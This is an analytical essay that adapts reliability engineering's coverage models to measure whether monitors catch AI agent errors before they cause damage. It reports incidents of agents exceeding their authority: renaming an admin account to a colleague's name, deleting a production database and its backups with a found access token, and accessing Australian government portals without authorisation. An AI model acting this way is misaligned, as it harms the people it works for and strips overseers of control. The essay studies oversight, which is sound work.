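# The Race Between Detecting an AI Agent's Error and the Damage It Does

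## Why the time at which an error is found matters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, and reading the result of each one before choosing the next. Agents make mistakes partway through their tasks, and many of these are easy to repair for a while. A wrong entry in a file, for example, is easy to change as long as nobody has relied on it. Later, such mistakes become harder to repair, and sometimes impossible. Engineers of fault-tolerant computers worked on a closely related problem decades ago, and some of what they learned applies to AI agents.

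In a hypothetical run, a company uses an agent to handle refunds. At step 6 the agent reads an invoice for 1,280 euros and types 1,820 into a spreadsheet. At step 8 it calculates the refund from the spreadsheet, at step 9 it copies the result into a case summary, and at step 11 it emails the customer a promise of 1,820 euros. At step 14, three steps after the email, a checking program compares the spreadsheet with the invoice and reports a mismatch.

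The late check helps a little, because someone can now correct the spreadsheet before the figure gets into the accounts, and the company knows it has to email the customer about the error. But the check came too late to prevent the promise to the customer. The same check at step 9 would have prevented the harm, and the fix would have been to correct one cell and rerun the calculation. A score that records only whether the checker found the error would be the same in both cases.

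A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions and the results it observed in one run. A step is one turn of the agent, usually one piece of reasoning and one action, and is the unit of time. Onset is the step at which the agent's state or action first becomes wrong, which is step 6 in the refund run. Detection is the moment when a checking program, a person or the agent itself flags the error. Damage is the event that ends the chance of repair, because the error has become irreversible or has spread beyond what a correction can reach. Detection time and damage time are both measured from onset, so in the refund run the damage time is 5 steps and the detection time is 8. A correction also needs time to take effect, so detection has to come before damage by some margin.

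### Hazard and survival

Both times vary from run to run. Another agent with the same wrong figure might send the email at once, or never send one. Statisticians describe such waiting times with two linked quantities. The hazard is the chance that the event happens in the next moment, given that it has not happened yet. The survival function is the probability that the event has not happened by a given time. Here is a made-up hazard of damage for errors like the one in the refund run, with the survival function that follows from it.

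| Steps since onset | Hazard of damage at this step | Errors out of 100 that do damage at this step | Survival function after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 18 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 36 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.18 |

Each value in the last column is the value above it multiplied by one minus the hazard, so S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t)), starting from S(0) = 1. At step 4, this gives 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36. Steps 4 and 5 have the same hazard, but less harm occurs at step 5 because only half as many errors remain that could cause it.

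Suppose a check always finds the error. It comes in time for 90 errors in 100 if it runs right after step 2, but for only 36 if it runs two steps later, even though its accuracy is the same.

The time to detection has its own hazard and survival function. The survival function may never fall to zero, because some errors would go unflagged however long the run continued. Some errors may likewise never cause damage, such as a wrong value in a file that no later step opens.

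### Coverage

Fault-tolerant computers are built to keep working after a part breaks, usually by switching in a spare, but the switching mechanism can also fail. Bobbio (1990), in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*, traces the standard treatment to IBM researchers who studied machines with standby spares. They combined everything that might happen during a recovery into one parameter, the coverage factor, which they defined as the probability of "surviving a failure without irreparable damage". They found that reliability depended heavily on it. Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, define it as the probability that a system recovers when a fault occurs.

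Coverage is a useful single number, but very different systems can share it. A fast checker might flag nine errors in ten immediately and never find the tenth, while a slow checker finds every error eventually but finds one in ten too late. Both have a coverage of 0.9. If damage arrives twice as fast, the fast checker's coverage stays at 0.9 but the slow one's falls. To improve, the fast checker has to recognise more kinds of error, while the slow one has to run earlier. An engineer who knows only the coverage figure cannot tell which improvement is needed.

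Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, defined coverage as a function of time. They injected faults into a running system, a distributed computer architecture from the European project Delta-4, and recorded when a chosen condition became true, such as the system having signalled an error. Coverage, C(t), is the probability that the condition has become true by time t. It rises and then levels off, generally below one because the mechanisms miss some faults altogether. The usual models use only this final level, a constant, as coverage. Arlat and Crouzet (1996), in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage*, described it as well known that dependability is sensitive to the timing of coverage as well as its final value, but noted that most earlier statistical work on fault-injection results had estimated only the final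 value.

Engineers had a good reason to leave time out of hardware reliability models. Bavuso, Rothmann and colleagues (1994) point out in *HiRel*, the manual for a NASA reliability program named HARP, that hardware typically fails after thousands of hours of operation, while handling a fault takes milliseconds to seconds. Because these times differ by about six orders of magnitude, HARP can calculate the odds of recovery separately and insert them into a model of the whole machine that treats recovery as instantaneous. McGough, Smotherman and Trivedi (1985) showed in *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage* that this method gives lower bounds on reliability, so the simplification errs on the safe side.

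The prediction's error depends on how much shorter the time scale of recovery is than that of failure. Bavuso and colleagues report a test on a system of two groups of three processors. The prediction was too pessimistic by 0.5 percent when the time scales differed by two orders of magnitude, and by 6 percent when they differed by one. When a recovery took about as long as a processor's expected running time before failure, the prediction was too pessimistic by about 80 percent. They called that last system hardly realistic, which is true for an aircraft computer.

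### What can interrupt a recovery

Even a half-second recovery leaves time for something else to happen first, which is where the idea of a race comes from. Dugan and Trivedi gave methods for modelling two types of event that interfere with recovery, whether the events arrive at random or at fixed times. They also modelled recovery itself in several ways. In a Markov model, the system moves between states at rates that depend only on its current state. A semi-Markov model lets the rates depend on how long the system has been in that state, and a nonhomogeneous Markov model lets them change with the time since the start. Dugan and Trivedi also included a version built on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place after random delays. These models differ largely in whether a hazard stays constant or changes over time, and modelling agents involves the same choice.

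In *Sufficiency and Necessity in Reliability Modeling*, a progress report on NASA-funded work, Geist describes coverage as the probability that recovery takes no longer than the time until the next fault. In one of his examples, a processor fails on average once in 40,000 hours and recovery takes half a second on average, so the chance that a particular second processor fails during a particular recovery is between three and four in a billion. Recovery nearly always finishes first, and designers worry about the exceptions only because they want the probability of failure over a whole mission to be about one in a billion.

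The HARP manual, on which Dugan and Trivedi also worked, lists four ways a recovery can end. The system may recover from a passing fault, such as a glitch in the power line, or it may take the faulty part out of service and carry on without it. The third ending is a near-coincident fault, which is a second, independent fault in a unit that matters to the recovery. Suppose that three processors vote on the commands of a fly-by-wire aircraft and one of them breaks. If another breaks before the system has removed the first, the working processors are no longer a majority. The fourth ending is a single-point failure, in which the original fault alone brings the system down.

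HARP includes a model, taken from an older program named CARE III, of how a single fault can make a system fail. While the fault is active, the system can detect it at one constant rate, and the fault produces errors at another. An error that escapes detection reaches the output at a third rate, and the system then fails.

An agent's damage looks much more like this escaping error than like the near-coincident fault. Nothing else had to go wrong in the refund run. The figure went from the spreadsheet into the calculation and then into the email, and each step was correct given the one before. Agents can also suffer a near-coincident fault, such as an unrelated slip made while repairing an earlier one, but a run can end badly without one. So the time available to detect an error before it does damage starts at the error itself, and its length depends on what the error touches.

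When a system detects an error, it can assume that the cause was transient and retry with the same component, or it can remove the component at once. Though retrying avoids discarding good hardware, Dugan and Trivedi showed that it can make the system less reliable unless detection is nearly perfect, because a retry while the fault is still present may produce an error that nothing can detect. An agent does something roughly similar when it is told of a problem and repeats its last step with the wrong spreadsheet still in place.

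### An agent goes on acting on its own error

The older models assume that the part of a system that detects an error is separate from the part that made it. When one component of a flight computer fails, the sound components detect the fault and work around it, so the faulty one does not plan the flight. In an agent, the wrong value enters the record the model uses to choose its next action, and the process that made the error is often the one best placed to detect it. The agent keeps working in the meantime, and each step is another opportunity to use the wrong value. A capable agent that works quickly will therefore sooner reach a step that does damage, such as sending an email that contains the value.

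Damage can therefore arrive within a few steps. Only timings from real runs can show how few, but the refund example, where the two clocks read 5 and 8, is plausible. Bavuso and colleagues set aside this case, in which both processes run on the same time scale, as hardly realistic. But an agent may send two emails during recovery, so recovery cannot be treated as instantaneous.

HARP accounts for interference when it computes the odds of recovery, and only then sets the duration to zero, so its estimate tends to be pessimistic. People who evaluate a checker for agents may do something that looks similar but lacks this safety margin. They run the checker over finished trajectories and report the share of errors it finds, without subtracting anything for interference. Every error found after the damage counts as a success, so the reported share can overestimate coverage but can't underestimate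 it.

The repair also gets bigger the longer an error goes undetected. A broken processor needs the same replacement whether the fault is found after one second or ten. In the refund run, a correction at step 7 means changing one cell, but by step 10 it also means changing the calculation and the summary, and somebody has to know that all three depend on the same mistake.

But agents have some advantages over hardware. Much of what they do is reversible, at least until its effects leave the machine, and many of their errors never matter. Arlat and colleagues saw something similar in their hardware experiments, where some errors appeared to do no harm although nothing had detected them. It was not always easy to tell why, because the error might still have been latent or an unobserved mechanism might have removed it. Similarly, when an agent writes a wrong figure and later overwrites it for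 an unrelated reason, it can be hard to tell from the trajectory why the error did no harm.

For anyone who runs or oversees an agent, this raises two questions. What share of its errors will be detected and corrected before they do damage? This share is coverage adjusted for timing. And what would raise it most: finding errors sooner, finding more of them, correcting them faster once found, or slowing the damage, for example by holding outgoing emails for a few steps?

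## Deciding what counts as onset, detection and damage

The refund run has one typing mistake, one alarm and one email, so few people would disagree about when its two clocks start and stop. Real runs are less clear-cut, and whoever measures them has to choose which wrong step starts both clocks, which warning stops the detection clock and which consequence stops the damage clock. Two people who choose differently can get very different coverage from the same logs.

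### Onset

Dependability engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. A fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the state, and a failure is a departure from what the service was supposed to do. A web page with the wrong price is a fault. The error begins when the agent reads the page and takes the price as true, and the times to detection and damage are both measured from that moment.

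A state can also go wrong without the agent changing it. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, point out that an old approval may expire before an agent relies on it. Onset is then the expiry, which may not appear in the trajectory.

Choosing between the first wrong state and the step that decided the outcome is harder. In Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs, people labeled the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues looked instead for the earliest step at which the state deviated in a way that led to the failure. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs they annotated, that step came before the decisive one. Their annotator was a language model that rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the study's 95 failed runs, so the exact count is uncertain, but the two definitions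 seem to disagree often enough to matter.

In the refund run, someone might call step 11 decisive and move onset there from step 6, since checking the invoice before sending the email would have prevented the harm. Detection time then falls from 8 steps to 3, and damage time from 5 to 0. Both times fall by the same amount, so the check still comes three steps after the damage. The choice of onset cannot change which event came first for any single error, but it does change the hazards. With onset at step 11, damage is immediate instead of taking a few steps, and a warning at step 9 would have a detection time of minus 2.

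A better reason to prefer the first wrong state is that a decisive step exists only in a run that failed. If the agent rereads the invoice at step 8 and fixes the cell, the run succeeds and has no decisive step. An analyst who starts from decisive steps therefore leaves out the errors that someone caught and fixed, which are the ones coverage is meant to count. But first wrong states are harder to find, because annotators usually work backwards from a failure and a successful run doesn't have one.

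### Detection

There may be long gaps between a checker raising a flag, someone who can act reading it, and a correction taking effect. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or escalates to a person. The response follows the flag almost immediately if the monitor halts the agent, but may take hours or days if the monitor escalates.

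It is simplest to end detection time when the error is flagged and count everything afterwards as response delay, since a better checker shortens detection time and a better on-call rota shortens response delay. The flag has to concern the error in question, because otherwise a checker that flagged every step would have a detection time of zero for every error. A remark in the agent's own reasoning that a figure looks odd is a borderline case. It seems fair to count it if it identifies what is wrong, and to record separately whether the agent acted on it, since an agent may notice a problem and carry on.

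The point at which a correction is complete also needs a definition. Zhang and Liu describe an agent editing a document, with an approved version saved at checkpoint A and a later, exploratory edit saved at checkpoint B. The edit at B fails a required check, and then a tool call fails. Restoring the newest checkpoint brings back B, and the log will show a successful restore of a document that had already failed its check. The response clock should therefore stop only when the wrong state is gone, which someone has to verify. The failed call may also have changed something external before it failed, so retrying it could make the same change twice, which would be a new error with its own onset.

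### Three kinds of damage

Sometimes an error can no longer be repaired because it had an effect outside the agent's system that cannot be undone, like the email promising 1,820 euros. Partnership on AI classes payments, deleted or overwritten data, and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. In other cases, the error has been copied to places that the saved state does not cover, so restoring that state does not remove every copy. Sometimes the run can no longer succeed even though nothing outside the system has been harmed, for example when an agent has spent its whole budget on the wrong approach.

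These moments are far apart in one publicly released run, which Wang and colleagues use as their running example. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. By the end of the run, the agent had copied nothing and nobody had restored the account's name.

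Wang and colleagues put onset at the agent's choice to rename an account rather than search the directory. Restoring the agent's own state would not undo the renaming, so if that restore is the only repair available, damage occurs with the first wrong action. If a human administrator can change the name back, the first irreversible action is the message, sent a little later. The task itself probably stayed achievable for much longer. For most of those 81 turns, the agent could still have searched the directory and written to the real Alex, until too few turns remained to get an answer and do the work.

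| Kind of damage | Damage time in the refund run | Damage time in the renamed-account run |
|---|---|---|
| An outside effect that nobody can undo | 5 steps (the email) | A few actions (the message) |
| Spread past what a restore reaches | 3 steps (the case summary), if only the spreadsheet has saved versions | Immediate (the account name) |
| The run can no longer succeed | Not reached by step 14, if success means paying the right refund | Somewhere late in the 81 turns |

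The check at step 14 of the refund run has a detection time of 8 steps. It is therefore three steps late, five steps late or in time, depending on the row.

The middle row depends on which restore is used, so the analyst has to specify it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before onset would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Detecting those errors sooner would not have made a restore work, and they needed a different kind of correction.

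Which row to use depends on who is measuring. A company whose agent writes to customers will care most about outside effects. An agent in a sealed test environment can do little harm outside it, so the useful question is whether the run can still succeed. Researchers who look for a point of no return in coding agents' runs mostly ask that question. Recording all three times and choosing afterwards is safest.

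### Steps, minutes and outside changes

The renamed-account run lasted 22 minutes and contains 98 agent actions, but only two of them, the rename and the message, changed anything outside the agent. Both came before the 81 turns of waiting, so they fell within roughly the first 17 actions. The average over the run is one outside change per 49 actions, but the rate was about one in eight or nine before the waiting began and zero afterwards. Using the average as a hazard per step would therefore understate the danger at the start and overstate it afterwards.

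Another weakness of step counts is that errors inflate them. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A stuck agent can therefore appear to survive for a long time when it has only repeated itself.

Counting outside changes avoids this and suits damage that happens outside, but it misses harm done by reading. An agent that copies confidential files has changed nothing, so the count should include every outside action that changes or discloses something.

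People take minutes or hours to respond, however fast the agent works. The agent that renamed its account took about 13 seconds per action, so it would have taken about 45 actions in the ten minutes a person might need to answer an alert. An agent twice as fast would have taken about 90. Clock time also keeps running after the agent has stopped, which matters when someone discovers the error weeks later. A detection time in minutes can't be compared with a damage time in steps, so the log needs the step number, the clock time and the count of outside actions for every event.

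### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, and the backups were deleted too. According to an account attributed to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and reposted as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

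Even ten minutes was too slow to prevent the damage in this case. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written on Railway's behalf, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's API, which deleted data immediately with no way to undo it. The same deletion on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, so a flag after ten minutes would have left nearly two days for the repair. Through the API, only a check that ran before the call could have prevented the damage. Railway has since given its API the same 48-hour window.

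The deletion turned out to be repairable. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer has set up any, and that it recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery, and Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* dates it to two days after the deletion. The loss was never irreversible if the provider's backups count, but it was irreversible immediately if only restores that PocketOS could perform itself count, since by Crane's account its newest usable backup was three months old.

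Nobody outside Railway could easily have known that at the time. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a database volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. An analyst relying on that answer would have put the damage time of the PocketOS deletion at zero.

Live Science reports that some rental firms could not find records for people arriving to pick up their cars, and recovering the data two days later did not help those customers. If damage is dated from when customers were affected, it came after the deletion but well before the restore, at a time that a log of the agent's run would not contain.

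### Three months in the Medicare portal

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. One of the sites, run by the agency Services Australia, was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates below, in Australian time, from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

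| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | Services Australia, having confirmed the flaw, takes the portal offline | 88 |

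The Australian prime minister dated the breach to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. That date fits the table because it was still 18 June in California, but logs should use one time zone.

The detection time is at most 54 days if OpenAI's note counts as the flag, and 83 if the flag has to reach the portal's owner. Someone able to close the hole read the email on day 84, because it had gone to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Most of the response delay came in the 29 days between OpenAI's note and its email.

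If damage means disclosure, it happened on the first morning. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account that the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though no individual patient records. Taking the portal offline kept out later intruders but could not undo the disclosure. OpenAI's email of 10 September mentioned only one change, a small test file that the model had created on the server. The email also reported that the model had been able to read parts of internal program files and settings, which a count of outside changes would have missed. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement lists them among the things the model retrieved. Analysts may have to revise a damage label months afterwards, and can do so only if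 someone has kept the raw record.

The choice of onset matters here because, according to Information Age, the agent had first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A monitor had some time to stop the run between that attempt and the Medicare breach, but almost none if onset is set at the breach itself. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. That would greatly shorten the 54 days, but it would have prevented the disclosure only if the alert had led someone to stop the agent before it read the files.

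### What to log for each error

Wang and colleagues require every entry that names a step to point to a specific step or line in the trajectory, so that readers can check it. If entries follow this rule, the following is enough to recompute both clocks under any of the definitions above.

- The step at which the state first became wrong, who or what judged it so, and the decisive step as well if the run failed.
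- Every flag that concerns the error, with its time, its source and what it pointed to.
- When somebody able to act read the flag, and when the correction took effect, with the check that confirmed it.
- A separate time for each kind of damage, or a note that none had occurred when observation ended.
- Which restores were available, who could perform them and what they covered.
- Every outside action that changed or disclosed something, the route it took and any undo window on that route.
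- The step number, the time in a single time zone and the running count of outside actions for each event.
- When and why the run ended. In 26 of the 58 hand-built Who&When runs, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

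## Calculating the share of errors caught in time

Effective coverage, c, is the share of errors detected and corrected before they do damage. It depends on how detection times and damage times vary from one error to the next.

This example uses the same made-up damage hazard for refund errors and adds a checker that runs after every step. If no damage occurred, the checker would flag 30 of the 100 errors after step 1, 20 after step 2 and so on, and would never find 10 of them. We assume for now that a correction takes effect as soon as the checker flags the error.

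| Steps since onset | Errors out of 100 the checker would flag | Share that has done no damage yet | Errors flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.00 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.90 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.72 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Total | 90 | | 67.8 |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it, and the entries in that column add up to a c of about 0.68. Multiplying is correct only if the two clocks are independent, meaning that knowing when the checker would flag an error doesn't help predict when the error would do damage. Independence is the simplest assumption to start with, but agents' errors may well violate it. For example, a mistake that touches many files might both spread sooner and be easier to see.

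Making the steps very short turns the sum into an integral. Let f(t) be the detection density, so that f(t) dt is the probability that detection falls between t and t + dt, and let S(t) be the survival function of damage. An error flagged in that short interval is still repairable with probability S(t), so the interval contributes f(t) S(t) dt. Adding up all the intervals gives

c = ∫ f(t) S(t) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

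The area under f alone is the eventual detection probability, p, the share of errors that the checker would find given unlimited time. In the table, p is 0.9. The remaining 10% of errors have an infinite detection time, so they add nothing to c.

Sorting the errors by damage time instead gives the same total, 67.8 in 100. Ten errors in 100 do damage at step 2. By then the checker has run once and found 30 percent of errors, so it catches 3 of the ten in time. It has found 50 percent by the time the next 18 do damage, so it catches 9 of those. It catches 25.2 of the 36 that do damage at step 4 and 14.4 of the 18 at step 5. The remaining 18 do damage later or never, and the checker catches 90 percent of them, or 16.2.

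The detection curve, F(t), is the share of errors that the checker would have flagged by time t. Effective coverage is the average of F(t) over the times at which errors do damage, with errors that never do damage counted at the curve's final value, p. The calculation can also start from the detection times and use the share of errors that have not yet done damage at each one. Both versions count the cases in which detection comes before damage.

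F is the same kind of curve as the coverage function that Arlat and colleagues measured by injecting faults. So if detection time and damage time are independent, an engineer can measure the checker in a test environment, measure damage times elsewhere, and combine the results. If damage always came exactly ten steps after onset, c would be F(10).

Averaging over damage times also helps show where a quicker check would help most. Moving ten of the checker's detections from step 2 to step 1 catches only one more error in 100 in time, because few errors do damage at step 2. Moving ten from step 4 to step 3 catches 3.6 more.

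### Constant hazards

The integral has a simple solution when both hazards are constant. Suppose every error the checker can find has the same constant detection hazard, δ, until it is flagged, and every error has the same constant damage hazard, η. The mean detection time of the findable errors is then 1/δ, and the mean damage time is 1/η.

Under these assumptions, f(t) = pδe^(−δt) and S(t) = e^(−ηt), and their product is pδe^(−(δ+η)t). The area under e^(−(δ+η)t) is 1/(δ + η), so

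c = pδ / (δ + η).

The fraction δ/(δ + η) is the chance that a findable error will be detected before it does damage, no matter how long it has already gone without either. It equals the mean time to damage divided by the sum of the mean times to detection and to damage.

Suppose p is 0.9, the mean detection time is 4 steps and the mean damage time is 10 steps. Then δ is 0.25, η is 0.1, and c is 0.9 × 0.25/0.35, or about 0.64. About 36 of every 100 errors are therefore not caught in time. The checker would never find 10 of these, and would find the other 26 too late.

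The two mean times affect c only through their ratio. If the agent works twice as fast and the checker runs once per step, the checker keeps up and c stays at 0.64. If the checker still takes as many minutes as before, the mean damage time falls from 10 to 5 in the original time units, and c falls to 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

The same formula gives the odds of a few in a billion in Geist's processor example, where lateness hardly matters. For a system of two self-checking units, Arlat and colleagues found that the importance of timing depends on the ratio of the fault rate to the rate at which the checking mechanisms reach a decision. This ratio is usually far below one, and the final level of coverage then matters most. The corresponding ratio for the agent, η/δ, is 0.4, and more than twice as many of its errors are detected too late as are missed.

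Arlat and colleagues also approximated the loss from interference as the rate of second faults multiplied by the mean processing time, which they subtracted from the final coverage. With the agent's numbers this gives 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5, well below 0.64. The approximation keeps only the first term of a series. That is accurate when processing nearly always finishes long before the next fault is due, but an agent's processing time is too close to the time between faults.

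The quantity 1 − c can exceed the share of errors that do harm, because it also includes errors that are never caught but never do damage. Suppose that one error in five can never do damage, and that the rest have the constant hazard above. The checker then catches about 69 percent of all errors before any damage, 29 percent do damage, and the remaining 2 percent are neither caught nor harmful. An evaluation that counts that 2 percent as damaging will slightly overstate how dangerous the agent is.

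### Response delay

An error has to stay repairable until its correction takes effect. If that happens r steps after the flag, at time D + r, where D is the detection time, then S(t + r) replaces S(t) in the integral.

With a constant damage hazard, the probability of surviving r more steps is e^(−ηr), whatever happened before, so a response delay of r steps multiplies the whole integral by that factor. A delay of 3 steps multiplies c by e^(−0.3), or 0.74, reducing it from 0.64 to about 0.48. If the damage hazard changes with time, the loss depends on when the flags come, so no single factor applies.

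The factor becomes very small when a person has to respond. The agent that renamed its account would have taken about 45 actions before someone answered an alert. At a damage hazard of 0.1 per action, the factor is e^(−4.5), about 0.01, and c falls below 0.01. The checker would still eventually find nine errors in ten, but almost always too late to prevent the damage.

A monitor that pauses the agent when it raises a flag avoids most of this loss, because the agent takes no further actions while the person is thinking. The pause doesn't stop consequences already under way elsewhere, such as another program reading the wrong file, and that damage continues at whatever speed the other program works.

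Response delays vary in practice, and the mean delay is a poor guide to the loss. Suppose nine corrections in ten take effect at once and the tenth takes 30 steps. The mean is still 3 steps, but the factor is 0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−3), or about 0.90, and c is 0.58, compared with 0.48 for a steady delay of 3 steps. The slow corrections almost always come too late, but they are only a tenth of the total, whereas a steady delay puts every correction at risk. An on-call team's average response time is therefore not enough to calculate c.

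### Order within a step

Real agents act in discrete steps, and detection and damage can happen in the same step. A checker can run between the agent's reasoning and its action, or after the action has taken effect.

Suppose that at every step the checker has a 0.5 chance of flagging an error that is still open, and the action has a 0.2 chance of doing damage. If the checker runs before the action takes effect, it flags 50 out of 100 errors on average. Of the other 50, 10 do damage and 40 remain open for the next step. The checker has therefore caught 50 of the 60 errors that were either flagged or did damage. The same proportion holds in every later step, so c, the share of errors caught in time, is 50/60, or about 0.83.

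If the checker runs after the action, 20 errors do damage first. The checker then catches half of the remaining 80, which again leaves 40 for the next step. This time it catches 40 of the 60 settled errors, so c is 0.67. Plugging 0.5 and 0.2 into the constant-hazard formula gives 0.71, which is wrong for both orders.

Checking before each action and checking after it differ only in the step where the error begins. Actions and checks alternate either way, so a check after one action is also a check before the next. A checker that runs after the action can't stop the first action, so it can catch in time only the 80% of errors that do no damage in that step. This lowers the share caught from 0.83 to 0.83 × 0.8, or about 0.67. In general, with a constant damage chance h per step, checking afterwards multiplies c by 1 − h, the same effect as a response delay of one step.

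How much a check's timing matters depends on what the first wrong action can do. When the refund agent typed 1,820 into a spreadsheet, that action alone could not harm anyone, so a check straight after it would have worked as well as one just before the next step. The call that deleted PocketOS's database did the damage itself, if we count only restores the customer could make. For such an action h is 1, so any check that runs afterwards has a coverage of zero. A check that runs beforehand has only one chance to catch the error, so its coverage is the share of these errors it detects on the first attempt.

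Order matters less if each step carries little risk. With a detection chance of 0.05 and a damage chance of 0.02 per step, the share of errors caught in time is 0.72 in one order and 0.71 in the other. But an average damage chance can hide how much order matters at a risky step, since an agent may take fifty harmless steps and then one that sends money.

### From one error to a whole run

The share c describes what happens to an error once it exists, but whether a long run survives also depends on how often the agent makes new ones. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, or stays contaminated.

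They set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05, and vary r. When r is 0.25, a contaminated run has a 0.30 chance per step of leaving that state, including a 0.25 chance of returning to clean, so c is 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. The chain allows only one outcome per step, so r and b already account for the order of events within a step. For example, if a checker with a 0.5 chance of detection runs before an action with a 0.2 chance of damage, then r is 0.5 and b is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

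The run makes about three errors per 100 steps, and one in six of them ends in irreversible failure, so the chance of failure per step is roughly q(1 − c) = 0.03 × 0.17, or 0.005. The chance of surviving 100 steps should therefore be about 0.995 to the power of 100, which is 0.61. The full chain gives 0.64, and Wang and colleagues report about 0.6.

The table repeats the comparison for other recovery probabilities, with q and b unchanged.

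| Recovery per step (r) | c | Estimated failure per step, q(1 − c) | Survival at 100 steps, estimated | Survival at 100 steps, full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.015 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.003 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The estimate is always too low because it counts each error as settled the moment it occurs. In the full chain, an error takes a few steps to settle, during which the run has not failed and cannot be contaminated again. With r at 0.25, a contaminated run settles after about three steps on average, and the gap is small. With no recovery, it takes 20 steps, and the estimate is less than half the true figure. *Conservativeness of Reliability Estimates Based on Instantaneous Coverage* established that the same assumption makes estimates err on the safe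 side in hardware models.

The first increases in r bring most of the benefit. Going from 0 to 0.25 raises survival at 100 steps from 0.11 to 0.64, while doubling r to 0.5 adds only 0.13. These numbers depend on the inputs, though, and Wang and colleagues call their parameters illustrative and the resulting curves computed illustrations. The value of 0.25 is a guess, and a generous one if people have to make the corrections.

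Surviving is also a weaker result than finishing with correct work. With r at 0.25, about 0.58 of runs are clean at step 100 and about 0.06 are contaminated but have not failed yet. If the runs end there, the work from those 6 percent still contains an error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain with success and failure as end states to recorded agent runs, and defines reliability as the probability of reaching success within a given number of steps. Under that definition, a run that is still going at the deadline does not count toward reliability, even if nothing has gone wrong.

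### What the three states leave out

A chain with a single contaminated state gives every error the same chance of recovery, which amounts to setting p to 1. To include errors that the checker can never find, the chain needs a second contaminated state with no recovery. If one error in ten enters that state and the other probabilities stay the same, c falls from 0.83 to 0.75, and survival at 100 steps falls from 0.64 to 0.54. Even a modest share of undetectable errors substantially reduces survival over a long run, because the agent keeps making errors.

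*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a split of this kind, with two contaminated states that have separate recovery rates. One is for runs that made a malformed tool call, which the software executing the call rejects. The other is for runs that made a well-formed but wrong call, which executes without raising an error. The model takes the agent's accuracy on each call, and the share of its errors that are malformed, from measurements.

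That model has no failed state, so it cannot be used to calculate c. Instead, contamination lowers the chance that later calls are correct by an amount called severity. The loss of accuracy at any moment is severity multiplied by the share of runs that are contaminated, so mild contamination that lasts a long time can reduce accuracy as much as severe contamination that clears quickly. This makes severity and recovery hard to estimate separately, so the study first checks how strongly the two estimates are correlated. Anyone who fits a recovery rate to agent logs faces a similar problem if they observe only whether later steps went well.

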